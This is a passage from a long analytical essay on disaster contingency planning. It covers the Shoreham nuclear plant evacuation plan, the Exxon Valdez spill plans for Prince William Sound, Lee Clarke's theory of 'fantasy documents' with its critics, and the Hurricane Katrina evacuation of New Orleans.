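LILCO still lacked the authority to direct traffic or order an evacuation. It argued that this would not matter in practice because county and state officials would respond to a real accident. The NRC's acting general counsel briefed the commissioners on this "realism" argument in June 1986 (Malsch, 1986, *Commission Review of Shoreham Appeal Board Decision on the Realism and Immateriality*). The next month the NRC ruled that it had to consider a utility's plan even where governments refused to cooperate, and accepted that those governments would make some effort in an emergency. In 1987 it amended its rules to allow a licensing board to presume that officials would generally follow the utility's plan.

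The assumption is sensible about willingness, since a police chief probably wouldn't let people drive toward a damaged reactor in order to win a lawsuit. It is less clear whether the police could carry out an unfamiliar plan alongside utility workers they had never trained with. The county was also in an awkward position, because its refusal had helped to create the inadequacy it complained of.

LILCO held another exercise in June 1988, and this time FEMA judged it favorably. In April 1989 the NRC granted a full-power license. By then LILCO had agreed with Governor Mario Cuomo to close the plant in return for higher electricity rates. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and had run only in low-power tests.

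### Clarke and Perrow's reading

Lee Clarke and the sociologist Charles Perrow used Shoreham as their case in *Prosaic Organizational Failure* (1996). They argued that organizations routinely fail in dull ways, such as garbled messages and late arrivals, and that disaster planners write as though this will not happen. In their view, LILCO's plan was a fantasy document, and its defenders had mistaken a symbolic plan for a functional one.

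The hearings support part of this. LILCO's witnesses cited its employees' experience of restoring electricity in bad conditions as evidence that they could handle a reactor accident. Clarke later called this reasoning typical of utilities, which often deal with storms but hardly ever with reactor accidents. Storm work teaches people to turn out at night and work long shifts, but not how to tell several hundred thousand frightened people to stay where they are.

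LILCO and the NRC staff had already answered such criticism in the 1980s. They argued that nobody had promised perfect safety and that a plan was meant to give trained people a flexible basis for their response. In their view, a hearing could raise endless hypothetical problems without showing that the plan was useless, and faults found in an exercise were a reason to correct the plan. FEMA's favorable finding in 1988 suggests that LILCO had corrected many of those faults.

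On the five questions, LILCO's plan does better than crisis relocation. Its workers existed, had trained and had taken part in exercises that exposed real faults. Judging by the county's poll figures, about 33,000 families lived inside the ten-mile zone. That is probably fewer people than left the Three Mile Island area with hardly any plan, although that evacuation took several days. The hearings also covered bad weather, cars without fuel and a strike by LILCO's employees. "Fantasy document" therefore seems too strong for the plan as a whole. The term better fits its promises that good announcements would keep most people outside the zone at home and that officials who had refused even to discuss the plan would carry it out competently.

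## The Exxon Valdez spill and the plans for Prince William Sound, 1977 to 1990

LILCO's plan went through years of hearings and two full exercises, but nobody ever had to use it. The oil spill plans for Prince William Sound received much less scrutiny, and responders needed them when the Exxon Valdez struck Bligh Reef at 12:04 a.m. on 24 March 1989. By 5:30 a.m., about 10 million gallons of crude oil had spilled into the water.

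Clarke spent ten days in Alaska that July, collecting documents and interviewing people from the organizations involved. He did about twenty interviews, including some by telephone before and after the trip. Two official inquiries give more detail about the equipment and the timing. Skinner and Reilly (1989), the heads of the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency, reported to the president in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) was an independent panel created by the state legislature.

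### Five plans and one large spill

The five plans were meant to fit together. The national plan provided for a federal coordinator, the regional plan for a team of agencies to advise the coordinator, and the state plan for Alaska's part in the response. The Coast Guard's local plan covered the port of Valdez and the Sound. Under all four, whoever spilled the oil was expected to do most of the work at first. The fifth plan belonged to the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, a consortium of seven oil companies that ran the pipeline. Alyeska was supposed to supply the boats and crews.

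Exxon had a sixth plan, which Clarke set aside because it mainly concerned the later cleanup, but it still caused trouble. In 1982 Exxon had told the state that its own team would manage a major spill from an Exxon ship, while under Alyeska's plan, Alyeska would stay in control unless a government agency took over. Exxon took over on the second day. Skinner and Reilly found that neither company's plan referred to the other's or settled who would command.

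Alyeska's plan was 248 pages long, and perhaps two-thirds of it was maps and equipment lists. It included a scenario for a spill of 4,000 barrels and, because state regulators had insisted, another for 200,000 barrels, or 8.4 million gallons. The larger scenario received about two pages of detail. Alyeska introduced it by calling such a spill "highly unlikely", partly because licensed masters or pilots commanded the tankers. The company told the state that it expected a spill of this size once every 241 years on average.

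The planned response relied on floating barriers called boom, skimmers that lift oil off the water, and chemical dispersants that break it into droplets. The planners assumed the same low seas for both spills, but a wind of eight knots for the smaller one and five for the larger. They also assumed that every message would arrive and that every agency would agree on what to do. They expected to recover 62.5 percent of the small spill, from the sea and the shore together, and 65 percent of a spill fifty times as large.

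The table compares the larger scenario, as Clarke summarized it, with what the two inquiries and Clarke reported about the real spill.

| | Alyeska's scenario | March 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spilled | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | 5-knot wind, waves under 2 feet | Mostly calm for two days, winds up to 73 mph on the third night |
| First boom and skimmers arrive | Within 5 hours | More than 14 hours after the first report |
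| Dispersant | No quantity given | Under 4,000 gallons at the terminal, nearly 500,000 needed |
| Communications | Flawless | Jammed telephone lines, gaps in radio coverage |
| Oil recovered at sea | 50% | About 1.5% recovered, dispersed or burned before the storm |
| Oil left behind | 5% "in the environment" | Oil on more than 1,200 miles of coast |

### The first three days

Alyeska's response barge was ashore without its equipment. Workers had unloaded the barge for cleaning after a smaller spill in January, and a winter storm had damaged its bow. Several feet of snow covered much of the gear. Only one man in the crew could operate both the forklift that brought equipment to the barge and the crane that lifted it aboard, so he went back and forth between them.

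Alyeska then switched its cranes to loading pumps for taking the remaining oil off the tanker, believing that the Coast Guard wanted this done first. The Coast Guard said it had only made a suggestion. The pumps were urgent because more than 40 million gallons were still aboard and the ship might capsize. The barge finally arrived at 2:54 p.m., according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission. That evening the crews stopped skimming because they had nowhere to put more oil. They had collected 8,820 gallons, less than a tenth of 1 percent of the spill.

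Alyeska was no better prepared to use dispersants. It had no aircraft or spraying equipment at Valdez, and there were only another 16,800 gallons of dispersant in Kenai and Anchorage. At the recommended ratio of one gallon of dispersant to 20 gallons of oil, the entire stock in Alaska would have treated about 4 percent of the spill.

Dispersants also need waves to mix them with the oil, and for two days there were hardly any. The calm weather in Alyeska's scenario suited the skimmers but made the dispersants nearly useless. On Sunday afternoon the wind rose and a dispersant trial worked, so the Coast Guard approved full use for the next day. That night the wind became a gale, which grounded the aircraft and drove the oil onto the beaches.

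### How the plan won approval

Alaska's regulators had disliked the plan from the beginning. In January 1977, months before any oil reached Valdez, the state official Randy Bayliss noticed that Alyeska had promised the same 11,000 feet of boom for three different purposes. The state wanted about 60,000 feet for the port and another 80,000 feet at sites around the Sound, but Alyeska refused. The Coast Guard thought the plan quite good, and federal and state pipeline officials approved it that June. In December Bayliss checked one of the plan's equipment lists against what was at the terminal and found that 137 of 170 items were broken or missing.

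Alaska had written stricter rules for tankers and spill plans, but the oil companies sued, and a federal court left the state with little power to enforce them. In 1982 Dan Lawn, who ran the state's environmental office in Valdez, wrote that Alyeska's promised recovery rates were 80 percent too high. The state approved the plan anyway six months later, noting that Alyeska had shown "on paper" that it could handle a major spill.

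Alyeska replaced its full-time spill crew with terminal workers who had other duties. James Woodle, its marine superintendent, warned the company's president in April 1984 that he seriously doubted Alyeska could clean up even a medium-sized spill, and the company dismissed him within hours.

Drills revealed similar problems but led to little change. A federal observer wrote that Alyeska did not seem to treat an October 1984 drill as a realistic spill. In November 1986 the crews practiced on floating oranges, and a state official judged their performance only narrowly acceptable. In June 1987 the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation conditionally approved the plan, and that approval was in force when the Exxon Valdez sailed.

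By then the state's own files were enough to answer most of the five questions. Nobody had shown that the plan could work at this scale, there was too little equipment, and the scenarios left out bad weather.

### Greed and complacency

Many Alaskans blamed greed. Realistic planning is expensive, and Alyeska had an interest in keeping costs down. Clarke accepted that greed mattered but thought it could not explain why so many other organizations went along. The state had approved the plan, and the Coast Guard had cut back its ability to monitor ships leaving Valdez. The word Clarke heard most often in his interviews was "complacent". When the Coast Guard's Vice Admiral Clyde Robbins heard about the accident, he said it was impossible because "we have the perfect system".

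This confidence had some basis in experience. Tankers had crossed the Sound safely more than 8,700 times in 12 years, according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission. Clarke argued that officials gave such good news too much weight and filtered out the bad, a habit he named the disqualification heuristic. But the safe crossings were evidence only about how often tankers ran aground, not about whether anyone could clean up a spill.

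Cost-cutting played a larger part in the plan's history than Clarke gave it. Alyeska had refused to buy boom, given up its dedicated crew and dismissed a manager who objected. But Clarke's main point still holds, because the company's savings do not explain why the state approved the plan.

The state signed the plan because its Valdez office was short of staff and its only serious penalty was to stop the oil. Bill Ross, who headed the environmental department when the state was reviewing the plan, told the Alaska Oil Spill Commission that he had never thought about shutting down the pipeline. Oil paid for about 85 percent of the state government's budget, so a shutdown would have hurt Alaska as well as Alyeska.

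### The defense of Sawmill Bay

Salmon hatcheries in the Sound were about to release their young fish when the oil came, and a few parts per million of oil in the water could kill them. One hatchery was at Sawmill Bay. Alyeska's plan promised boom there within six hours, even for the smaller spill, but nobody in charge sent any for days.

In Clarke's account, fishers from Cordova and other villages asked without success for Exxon and then the state to protect the bay. They pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and kept the oil out. Clarke concluded that the fishers could act because, unlike the officials, they had no organization to paralyze them.

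The Alaska Oil Spill Commission gave a different account. The fishers' association, Cordova District Fishermen United, had 75 boats ready by noon on the first day, but Exxon and Alyeska did not accept its offers. On the fourth night Dennis Kelso, the state's environmental commissioner, brought the fishers together with Exxon and the Coast Guard, and they organized a fleet to defend three hatcheries. By 5 April, 66,000 feet of boom surrounded the hatchery at Sawmill Bay, nearly two-thirds of all the boom then in use and six times what Alyeska had been willing to buy in 1977.

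The accounts agree that the fishers knew what to do and lost several days trying to get help, but differ over who made the defense of the bay possible. Clarke probably overstated the advantage of having no organization, since the fishers had an association and, by the fourth night, the cooperation of Exxon and two governments. Their problem was a lack of authority. They had boats and knew the water, but no plan gave them a part in the response. They chose a manageable task, since keeping oil out of one bay takes far less equipment than collecting it from the open Sound.

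### Could the plan have worked?

Some people in Alaska thought the plan was basically sound and that Alyeska and Exxon had carried it out badly. In their view, responders wasted two days when the water was "as calm as glass". Paul O'Brien, the state official who had negotiated the plan, believed Alyeska could have contained the oil first and then brought in help. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission printed a state graph according to which the plan, if carried out on time, would have recovered the whole spill within 72 hours. The commission concluded that a well-prepared and well-executed plan might have kept the oil from ever reaching shore.

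Alyeska could have done better. It could have kept the barge loaded, or told the state that the barge was out of service. When the tanker Thompson Pass leaked 71,000 gallons of oil at the terminal that January, boom already surrounded the ship, and Lawn gave the company an A for containment.

Nearly all the oil that spilled left the Exxon Valdez within about five hours, so even a barge that met Alyeska's five-hour target would have arrived too late to put boom around the ship before the oil escaped. Its crew would also have run out of storage by about mid-morning, since they filled it in only about four hours that afternoon and evening. Two larger barges were there by Saturday morning, but together they could hold only 60,000 barrels, and Alyeska's scenario had 100,000 barrels recovered at sea.

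Slow skimming hindered the cleanup more than the late start did. By early Sunday afternoon, after two calm days and with more skimmers at work, crews had collected about 2,000 barrels, a fiftieth of the amount in the scenario. The scenario's figure, however, included some oil that crews would wash off the rocks later. Skinner and Reilly concluded that booms and skimmers alone could not handle a spill of 10 million gallons with the technology of the time. Clarke later wrote that nobody had ever recovered even 20 percent of a spill on open water.

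The equipment shortage is therefore strong evidence against the idea that a sound plan was badly executed. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission also found that no company or government had the resources to deal with a spill this large in the Sound. Its more hopeful conclusion makes sense only for a plan with far more boom, skimmers and storage than Alyeska's. Nobody can say how much oil such a plan would have kept off the beaches. "Fantasy document" is a fair description of the plan Alaska approved, at least of its 200,000-barrel scenario. However, Alyeska did have the people and equipment to deal with small spills at its own dock.

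### What replaced it

The Alaska Oil Spill Commission called cleanup methods "primitive and inadequate" and wanted prevention to come first. Safety measures in the Sound now largely follow that advice. Two weeks after the spill, the state issued an emergency order to Alyeska, and the company set up the Ship Escort/Response Vessel System that year. Two tugs now accompany each loaded tanker through the Sound, ready to hold or tow it if it loses power or steering. The tankers have double hulls. A Coast Guard study estimated that a double hull could have reduced the 1989 spill by up to 60 percent.

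In June 1990 Governor Steve Cowper signed a state law that set a response standard separate from the national one that followed. Operators of the largest tankers must have the means to contain and clean up 300,000 barrels, more than the Exxon Valdez spilled, within 72 hours. Tankers and terminals may not operate without an approved plan, and they must comply with it.

Alyeska keeps a standing fleet of response barges with skimmers and storage, and stores boom near the hatcheries. It also contracts with several hundred fishing boats, whose crews train every year and take part in regular drills. The companies ignored help from people like these in 1989, but the crews now have a defined job and know who will pay them. In 2018 a new contractor, Edison Chouest Offshore, took over the escort and response work with a mostly new fleet.

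These arrangements are far stronger than the ones they replaced, though no spill of comparable size has tested them. The 72-hour standard specifies what operators must have ready but does not guarantee how much oil they would recover. Tankers may also sail in seas too rough for skimming, when protecting the Sound depends almost entirely on the tugs preventing a spill.

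## Lee Clarke's argument and its critics, 1989 to 2011

Clarke returned from Alaska wanting to explain how so many competent people had written, reviewed and approved a plan that could not work at the scale it promised. He gave a first answer in his 1989 field report and a fuller one ten years later in *Mission Improbable*, which drew on about a dozen cases, including the Postal Service's nuclear plans, Shoreham and the Alaskan spill.

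### The argument in five steps

1. Some organizations run dangerous systems or have to protect people from them. They must claim that they can control a disaster even if nobody has ever controlled one like it.
2. Planners turn uncertainty into risk. They write about an event they know very little about as if they could estimate its probability and its consequences.
3. To support the estimates, planners borrow experience from familiar events through apparent affinities, as LILCO did with its storm work.
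4. Experts put the plan into technical language and regulators approve it, so it gains authority without passing a test.
5. The approved plan reassures politicians, the public and the organization's own staff, and the dangerous system keeps running.

Clarke made this argument in a moderate form and a strong one. In a passage from his book that Eriksson quotes in *Preparing for Preparedness* (2010), Clarke says plans are blueprints for action but "also rhetorical devices designed to convince others of something". The publisher's abstract goes further, describing the plans as having "no chance to succeed". The moderate form is easier to defend, because a plan can persuade people and still contain some useful instructions.

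### From uncertainty to risk

A car insurer deals with risk, because millions of past accidents show how often drivers crash. Nobody had comparable records for very large oil spills in Prince William Sound, so planners there faced uncertainty. Alyeska still gave the state a figure for how often to expect them. Guillén thought Clarke's account of how planners turn such uncertainty into a risk that people will accept was perhaps the book's key contribution.

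Even on Alyeska's own estimate of one large spill in 241 years, two pages were too few. The company expected its terminal to operate for 30 years. If large spills happen at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 12 percent. Clarke likewise argued, without the calculation, that any single tanker voyage was very unlikely to end in a spill but that the probability over the whole life of the oil trade was fairly high. He added that a low probability does not indicate how bad the event would be.

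### When an affinity is real

Planners cannot avoid borrowing from experience. Brändström, Bynander and 't Hart (2004), in *Governing by Looking Back*, describe precedents as one of the shortcuts policymakers use when they cannot get information fast enough. The difficulty is telling whether a past case really resembles the present one or only appears to.

The disaster researcher Enrico Quarantelli distinguished the needs that a disaster itself creates from those that the response creates. Floods create a need for pumps and sandbags, and reactor accidents create a need for radiation monitoring. In both, the response requires officials to inform the public, find out what is happening and agree on who does what. Eriksson, who applies the distinction to Swedish towns, found that one municipality had to meet some of the same needs, such as getting information out, in a flood in 2004 and a severe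 storm in 2005.

Experience of storms can help a utility plan for a reactor accident, but mainly with the second group of tasks. Clarke's term best fits a claim that such experience helps with more than those tasks. The oil planners made a different kind of mistake by considering the right hazard at the wrong scale. Checking an affinity therefore involves examining both the task and its size.

### The disqualification heuristic

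Psychologists had mostly studied heuristics, or mental shortcuts, in ordinary people. Clarke found his disqualification heuristic, the habit of filtering out bad news, among professionals.

Organizations can build this filter into their procedures by deciding who gets a hearing, so it is more than personal optimism. Clarke reported that at the 1977 licensing hearings for Three Mile Island, environmental groups critical of the plant had one expert witness and its supporters had 55. He contrasted this with air safety inspectors, who welcome even inaccurate accident reports because these may reveal a weakness nobody had thought of. In *Organizational disasters*, Choo (2008) also listed denial of risk among the reasons organizations miss warnings, using cases such as the collapse of Barings Bank and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

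*On the Edge*, a study by Alfred Marcus and Mary Nichols of two nuclear power plants over several years, gave a less psychological explanation for neglected warnings, tracing them partly to limited resources and how managers allocated them. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. More staff would help overworked officials, but would do little for officials who discount bad news unless the new staff disagreed with them. Alaska had both problems, since the state's Valdez office was short of staff and Alyeska dismissed the manager who had warned its president.

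### Over-organization and spurious consensus

Clarke suggested that the response in Alaska was slow because there had been too much organization, though many people blamed a lack of it. Organizations work by routine, and a routine that suits one job makes other jobs harder. His own university could find parking for most of its 35,000 undergraduates, but getting it to refund an overpayment took more effort than the money was worth. Catastrophes happen too rarely for anyone to develop good routines for them.

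Clarke admitted that the strong form of this thesis would be an overstatement, and it is the weakest part of the theory. One of his own examples is evidence against it. In 1984 a truck spilled Navy torpedoes at a freeway junction near Denver, and the city took nine hours to find out how to respond. He attributed the delay partly to unclear jurisdictions, which are a lack of organization in the ordinary sense. The idea is useful as a warning that good performance in daily business is poor evidence of readiness for a catastrophe.

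Clarke's third barrier, spurious consensus, arises when an organization assumes that the public shares its view of a risk because few people have objected. In Alaska, officials and companies had talked almost entirely about the jobs and tax revenue that oil would bring. Nobody had seriously debated the risk of tanker spills in public, so the lack of protest did not mean that people had accepted the risk. Clarke hypothesized that the more organizations control the early discussion, the stronger the later opposition will be.

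He applied this to the plan for storing American nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which Congress had imposed on the state in 1987. Two years later he wrote that the consensus the Department of Energy was trying to build would almost certainly be spurious. Nevada kept opposing the plan, and in 2010 the department moved to withdraw its license application. One correct forecast doesn't prove the hypothesis, but Clarke made it long before he could know the outcome.

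### Approval and conflict

An official at a desk can check whether a plan has a chapter on communications and a list of skimmers, but testing whether the skimmers work means paying for a boat and a crew. Regulators therefore tend to reward completeness, as when Alaska accepted that Alyeska had shown its ability "on paper".

Crisis managers seem to judge performance in a similar way. Svensson (2024), in *Crisis managers would benefit from a more flexible approach*, describes a study by Edward Deverell and Adrian Ganic that produced eleven indicators of good crisis management, all of which emphasized rationality, control or following routines and plans. By these standards, a manager who follows a bad plan could score better than one who abandons it.

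Clarke's view that such plans result from conflict among organizations developed from an earlier book about a contaminated office building in Binghamton, New York. In that book, Clarke (1991) attributed decisions about acceptable risk more to relationships among organizations than to any single authority. Guillén lists the parties whose conflicts shape the plans, including regulators, courts, local governments, consultants, protest groups and the press.

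Alyeska wrote its thin scenario for a large spill only because the state insisted, so pressure for safety helped produce the fantasy document. This is awkward for people who campaign for tougher planning rules, because a regulator who demands a plan will probably receive one even when nobody can do what it describes.

Planners are often sincere. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, two researchers interviewed city and state officials for an article in the journal Social Text. The mayor had moved emergency functions into his own office, and hardly anyone used the hurricane plan that the city's emergency agency had spent years preparing. An agency staff member said this "tore the gut out of this agency".

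### Plans as ceremony

Clarke was working in an established tradition. In *Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them, whether or not they help with the work. When a procedure would get in the way, staff keep it separate from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Organizations also avoid inspecting their results too closely. A school, for example, may define carefully who counts as a qualified teacher but seldom look at what happens in the classroom.

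Emergency plans are unusually easy to decouple from daily work. Parents would probably notice within a year if a school taught nothing, but tankers had sailed from Valdez for 12 years before anyone needed the plan for a very large spill. Unlike a job title, though, a plan contains claims about hours, boats and gallons that outsiders can check, as Randy Bayliss did with Alyeska's equipment list.

### Useless or harmful?

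Guillén's main criticism was that Clarke could not decide what effect fantasy documents have. In parts of the book they seem to have none, because organizations carry on with their routines. Toward the end, Clarke argues that they do harm by making organizations less vigilant, less likely to learn and less interested in prevention. Guillén suspected that the second view was correct but wanted better support for it.

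Karl Weick, an organizational psychologist who reviewed Clarke's book, argued that plans can both harm and help. In *Managing the Unexpected*, he and Kathleen Sutcliffe wrote that plans lead people to look for what they expect and miss what they don't. But Weick also liked to tell a story, which may not be true, about Hungarian soldiers lost in the snow in the Alps. They found a map, calmed down and made their way back to camp, where their lieutenant saw that it was a map of the Pyrenees. Perhaps a wrong plan can help by giving people the confidence to start moving, though the soldiers were lucky that the wrong map did not lead them over a cliff.

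Whether a plan does harm depends on what people give up because they trust it. The Alaskan evidence on this is mixed. Clarke thought Alyeska had weakened its spill crew because it was so confident in the safety of the whole system, but the change also saved money. State approval of the plan allowed the tankers to keep sailing, but the state probably wouldn't have stopped them if it had refused approval. To show harm, a researcher would need to find a particular precaution that somebody dropped because the plan seemed to make it unnecessary. Clarke's claim that fantasy documents are dangerous is plausible, but he supported it less well than his claim that they exist.

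### Good plans and bad outcomes

In *Contingency planning for crisis management*, Eriksson and McConnell (2011) argued, against the usual assumption, that successful planning before a crisis does not guarantee a good response and that failed planning does not automatically lead to a bad one. Eriksson's thesis explains that results also depend on how familiar the crisis is, how leaders make decisions under stress, what resources their organizations have, what volunteers do and whether political conflicts break out.

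Sandy partly supports the second half of this argument. According to Social Text, community and religious groups, including the activist network Occupy Sandy, coordinated most of the largest relief effort in the city's history without any disaster plan. One organizer said they were there the day after the storm, while the Red Cross and FEMA took at least ten days. This is a participant's account, and distributing supplies is easier to improvise than evacuating a hospital. The organizers also had a network of people who already knew one another, which planning meetings are supposed to create.

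Eriksson and McConnell are right that a failed response does not by itself show that the plan was a fantasy. Their argument is weaker against Clarke's central claim, which is about whether planners had any tested means of doing what they promised, because a reviewer can check that before a disaster happens.

Researchers disagree more broadly about how useful plans are. Capano and Toth (2024), in *Controversial issues in crisis management*, found that some scholars want plans as detailed as possible, while others think detailed plans mislead people in complex crises. They also found no agreement on which events to plan for or how much discretion plans should leave to people at the scene.

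### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Eriksson urges caution about judging planners in hindsight, because after a disaster the warnings that mattered are easy to pick out from the hundreds that didn't. A critic who knows that a storm grounded the aircraft on the third day, for example, will look for the missing page on storms. Eriksson suggests asking what anyone could reasonably have expected of the planners. This objection is weaker in the Alaska case, because officials had written down many of the plan's faults years before the spill.

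Clarke's choice of cases raises a separate problem. He acknowledged that he had concentrated on failure because we usually learn more from criticism than from praise, and he thought organizations were generally better at predicting the future than most others. But a study of failures alone cannot show what caused them. If every oil spill plan assumed calm seas, including the plans that worked, the assumption might still be foolish, but it could not explain why one response failed and another succeeded.

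This problem is less serious for *Mission Improbable* for two reasons. Guillén reports that the book also covers several disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage. And Clarke cannot have chosen the nuclear-war plans or Shoreham for a failed response, because neither disaster happened. But that also means those cases cannot confirm that the plans would have failed.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a better remedy. After three books about how things go wrong, including one on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, she chose air traffic control, which mostly works, for her fourth. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2023) calls it her "negative case". The equivalent for Clarke would be to choose a set of plans without regard to their outcomes and judge them before those outcomes were known.

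A smaller reservation is that Charles Perrow, who wrote the 1996 paper on Shoreham with Clarke, had taken a side in the dispute over the plant. According to his curriculum vitae, he worked in 1986 as a consultant to the Suffolk County Legislature in its effort to stop the plant. His argument may still be right.

### Is reassurance a bad thing?

Clarke treated reassurance mainly as a danger. Eriksson counts managing public fear among the aims of planning, and a plan can do this even if no disaster comes. Brown and Eriksson (2008), in *A plan for (certain) failure*, write that plans serve at least a "palliative function". Fear can itself do harm, including practical harm. If people outside an evacuation zone are calm and stay at home, as LILCO hoped, those inside it can get out faster.

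But reassurance also affects what people choose. Residents who believe in an evacuation plan may accept a reactor they would otherwise have opposed, or make no arrangements of their own. They cannot weigh these choices properly if the plan is much worse than they think. Clarke also argued that false promises destroy trust once people discover the truth, so the reassurance may be temporary.

Brown and Eriksson wanted planners to write down their organization's weaknesses and prepare for the possibility that it would partly fail. This resembles the frank admission of limits that Clarke hoped for. They recognized that politicians and planners dislike admitting weakness, and that publishing a critical service's weak points could put it at greater risk. Neither they nor Clarke offered much evidence on whether frankness would lose an organization more trust than it gained, and the question remains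 open.

### Reports on lessons learned

The political scientist Birkland applied Clarke's term to reports on lessons learned. He argued that many of these reports have little to do with the real causes of a disaster, and that people generally ignore them after publication. Officials can get away with this because it is hard to test whether anyone has learned anything.

In a summary for the website The Society Pages, he described five patterns:

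- Governments change policy at once, with little attempt to learn. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, passed soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001.
- Investigators produce an obviously incomplete report that states the obvious or protects officials. He put the White House report on Hurricane Katrina in this group.
- Investigation and policy change both happen but have little to do with each other. The Department of Homeland Security came into being two days before the commission on the September 11 attacks.
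- A careful investigation leads to no change, because of cost, delay or political opposition.
- A careful investigation leads to changes based on its findings. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA began inspecting heat shields much more closely and took steps against damage from falling foam.

Birkland called the reports in the first three groups "fantasy learning documents". Only the last group showed the kind of learning he wanted. He noted that investigators often recommend what they already favored, as when engineers call for spending on infrastructure.

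Some of these judgments are easier to defend than others. The commission cannot have inspired the new Department of Homeland Security because, as a matter of record, it did not yet exist. Judging that a report's writers made no serious attempt to learn requires more interpretation. Sullivan Faith, Jackson and Willis (2011) examined 70 reports more systematically in *Text Analysis of After Action Reports to Support Improved Emergency Response Planning*. They concluded that such reports could serve as data on how responses fail, but would be more useful if their writers explained causes and consequences more explicitly. This suggests that many reports contain useful information but are incomplete.

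### What would count against Clarke

The theory explains nothing if a plan is judged a fantasy or not solely by whether the response failed. It is testable only if the label depends on what planners and reviewers could have known beforehand. Different parts of the theory can then be wrong in different ways.

| Clarke's claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Organizations must claim control of disasters they have never faced | An organization says openly what it could not do, and regulators still let it operate |
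| Planners rely on affinities that are only apparent | Methods proven in small emergencies work about as well in a much larger one |
| Regulators approve plans without proof that they work | Regulators reject a complete plan because it failed a test, before any disaster |
| Fantasy documents cannot guide a response | Responders use an untested plan in an unprecedented disaster and achieve most of what it promised |
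| Fantasy documents make organizations less vigilant | Organizations with overconfident plans train and buy equipment as much as others do |

A single exception would refute only the strong form of the theory, since responders are sometimes lucky. Several similar exceptions would seriously weaken the moderate form too. The licensing board's 1988 decision on Shoreham is already a partial exception to the third claim, because the judges found the plan inadequate based on an exercise. Alaska's stricter 1990 rules are not an exception, because they came after the spill.

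Unused plans are harder to interpret. New York's officials set aside their hurricane plan, so it had little influence on them, but nobody learned whether it would have worked.

In 2010, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico from BP's damaged well, Clarke predicted that BP would recover less than 20 percent of it. He defined a successful response to a spill on open water as one that recovers at least that share.

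## Hurricane Katrina and the evacuation of New Orleans, 2004 to 2008

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana on the morning of 29 August 2005, six years after Clarke published *Mission Improbable*. Levees broke, and water covered about 80 percent of New Orleans. The arrangements for evacuating people who could drive before the storm worked well, but officials had made hardly any for people who could not. Both groups faced the same storm on the same weekend, so comparing their evacuations avoids some of the problems with studying only failures.

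### All lanes outbound

New Orleans is hard to leave because only two or three routes lead out, and drivers must go at least 45 to 80 miles to get clear. After a near miss in 1998, the 13 parishes (counties) of southeast Louisiana asked the state for a contraflow plan, which would open the inbound lanes of highways to outbound traffic.

Louisiana first used contraflow in September 2004, for Hurricane Ivan, and it went badly. Parishes disagreed about who should leave first, and traffic jammed at Baton Rouge and Slidell. People leaving the New Orleans area lost 12 to 15 hours, according to *Pre-Storm Evacuations*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report on Katrina. Some nursing-home residents died on the road.

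The governor ordered the state police and the transportation department to produce a better plan. They consulted traffic engineers, parish leaders and groups of residents, and in April 2005 the 13 parishes signed an agreement on the order of departure. The parishes nearest the Gulf would start evacuating 50 hours before landfall. New Orleans and neighboring Jefferson Parish would wait until about 30 hours before, when contraflow would begin. New routes kept traffic away from the two bottlenecks, and Mississippi agreed to receive cars.

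Contraflow for Katrina ran from 4 p.m. on Saturday, 27 August, to 5 p.m. on Sunday. About a million people left, with delays of two to three hours at most, and no cars were waiting when it ended. The parishes did not cooperate perfectly. St. Bernard Parish's emergency director said he had not coordinated his Saturday evacuation with the other parishes because he feared that the larger ones would go first, as Jefferson had done for Ivan. The state also had less time than it had planned for, because the forecast had shifted toward Louisiana only on Friday, as a House committee noted in *A Failure of Initiative*. The plan had enough slack to work despite both problems.

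### The people without cars

The city acknowledged in its emergency plan that about 100,000 residents had no transportation of their own. SSRC's *The Evacuation of Older People* reports that 38,000 households had no car in the 2000 census, which is consistent with the city's number if each household had two or three people. The city promised "special arrangements" for these residents and put the Regional Transit Authority, which ran the buses, in charge of transportation.

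The transit authority owned 372 buses, and its managers thought each could take 40 people and their luggage out of the city. The whole fleet could move 14,880 people at a time, so moving 100,000 people would take seven trips. But only about 100 of the 650 drivers volunteered for evacuation duty. They could drive 100 buses and move 4,000 people at a time, which meant 25 trips of at least 45 miles each way. The school board had buses too, but the city could not get drivers for those either. The city needed trains, outside bus companies or several more days.

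Terry Tullier, New Orleans's emergency director until 2004, had realized that the city lacked the resources for an evacuation. He helped develop Operation Brother's Keeper, in which churches would match members who had spare seats with members who had no car. When Katrina arrived, its organizers had not yet settled on meeting points or destinations. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *State and Local Evacuation Plan Assessment*, a review of the region's plans prepared for Congress, credits the program with moving 60 percent of the people without cars in Jefferson Parish, a surprisingly high figure for a pilot program.

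Tullier also approached the transit authority, the school board and Amtrak about carrying people out of the city. After he retired, his post was vacant from December 2004 to March 2005, and the city's health director, Kevin Stephens, took over the work on his own initiative. Stephens drafted agreements with all three organizations and with the cities of Baton Rouge and Hammond, but only Amtrak saw its draft.

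Tullier's successor, Joseph Matthews, inherited the drafts but did not know whether the shelters had enough room or how passengers would travel on from the railroad station at Hammond. He worried most about the shortage of drivers. In June 2005 his superior, Terry Ebbert, stopped the negotiations because hurricane season had begun, explaining, "You can't go to war still drafting your plan." Nobody had signed any of the agreements. The Senate committee thought the city could have kept working on them, since city staff found time for a planning workshop in July.

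The state was no better prepared. In April 2005 it made its Department of Transportation and Development responsible for evacuation transportation. The department's head, Johnny Bradberry, did not necessarily agree with the assignment but signed the new state plan to "keep things moving". He later told the Senate committee, "We have done nothing to fulfill this responsibility." The department's emergency coordinator said he first heard of the duty on the weekend before Katrina. Bradberry objected that nobody had asked his department for vehicles. But the city had described its shortage of drivers to state and federal officials at the July workshop, and a department preparing for the job would have known about it.

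### The last weekend

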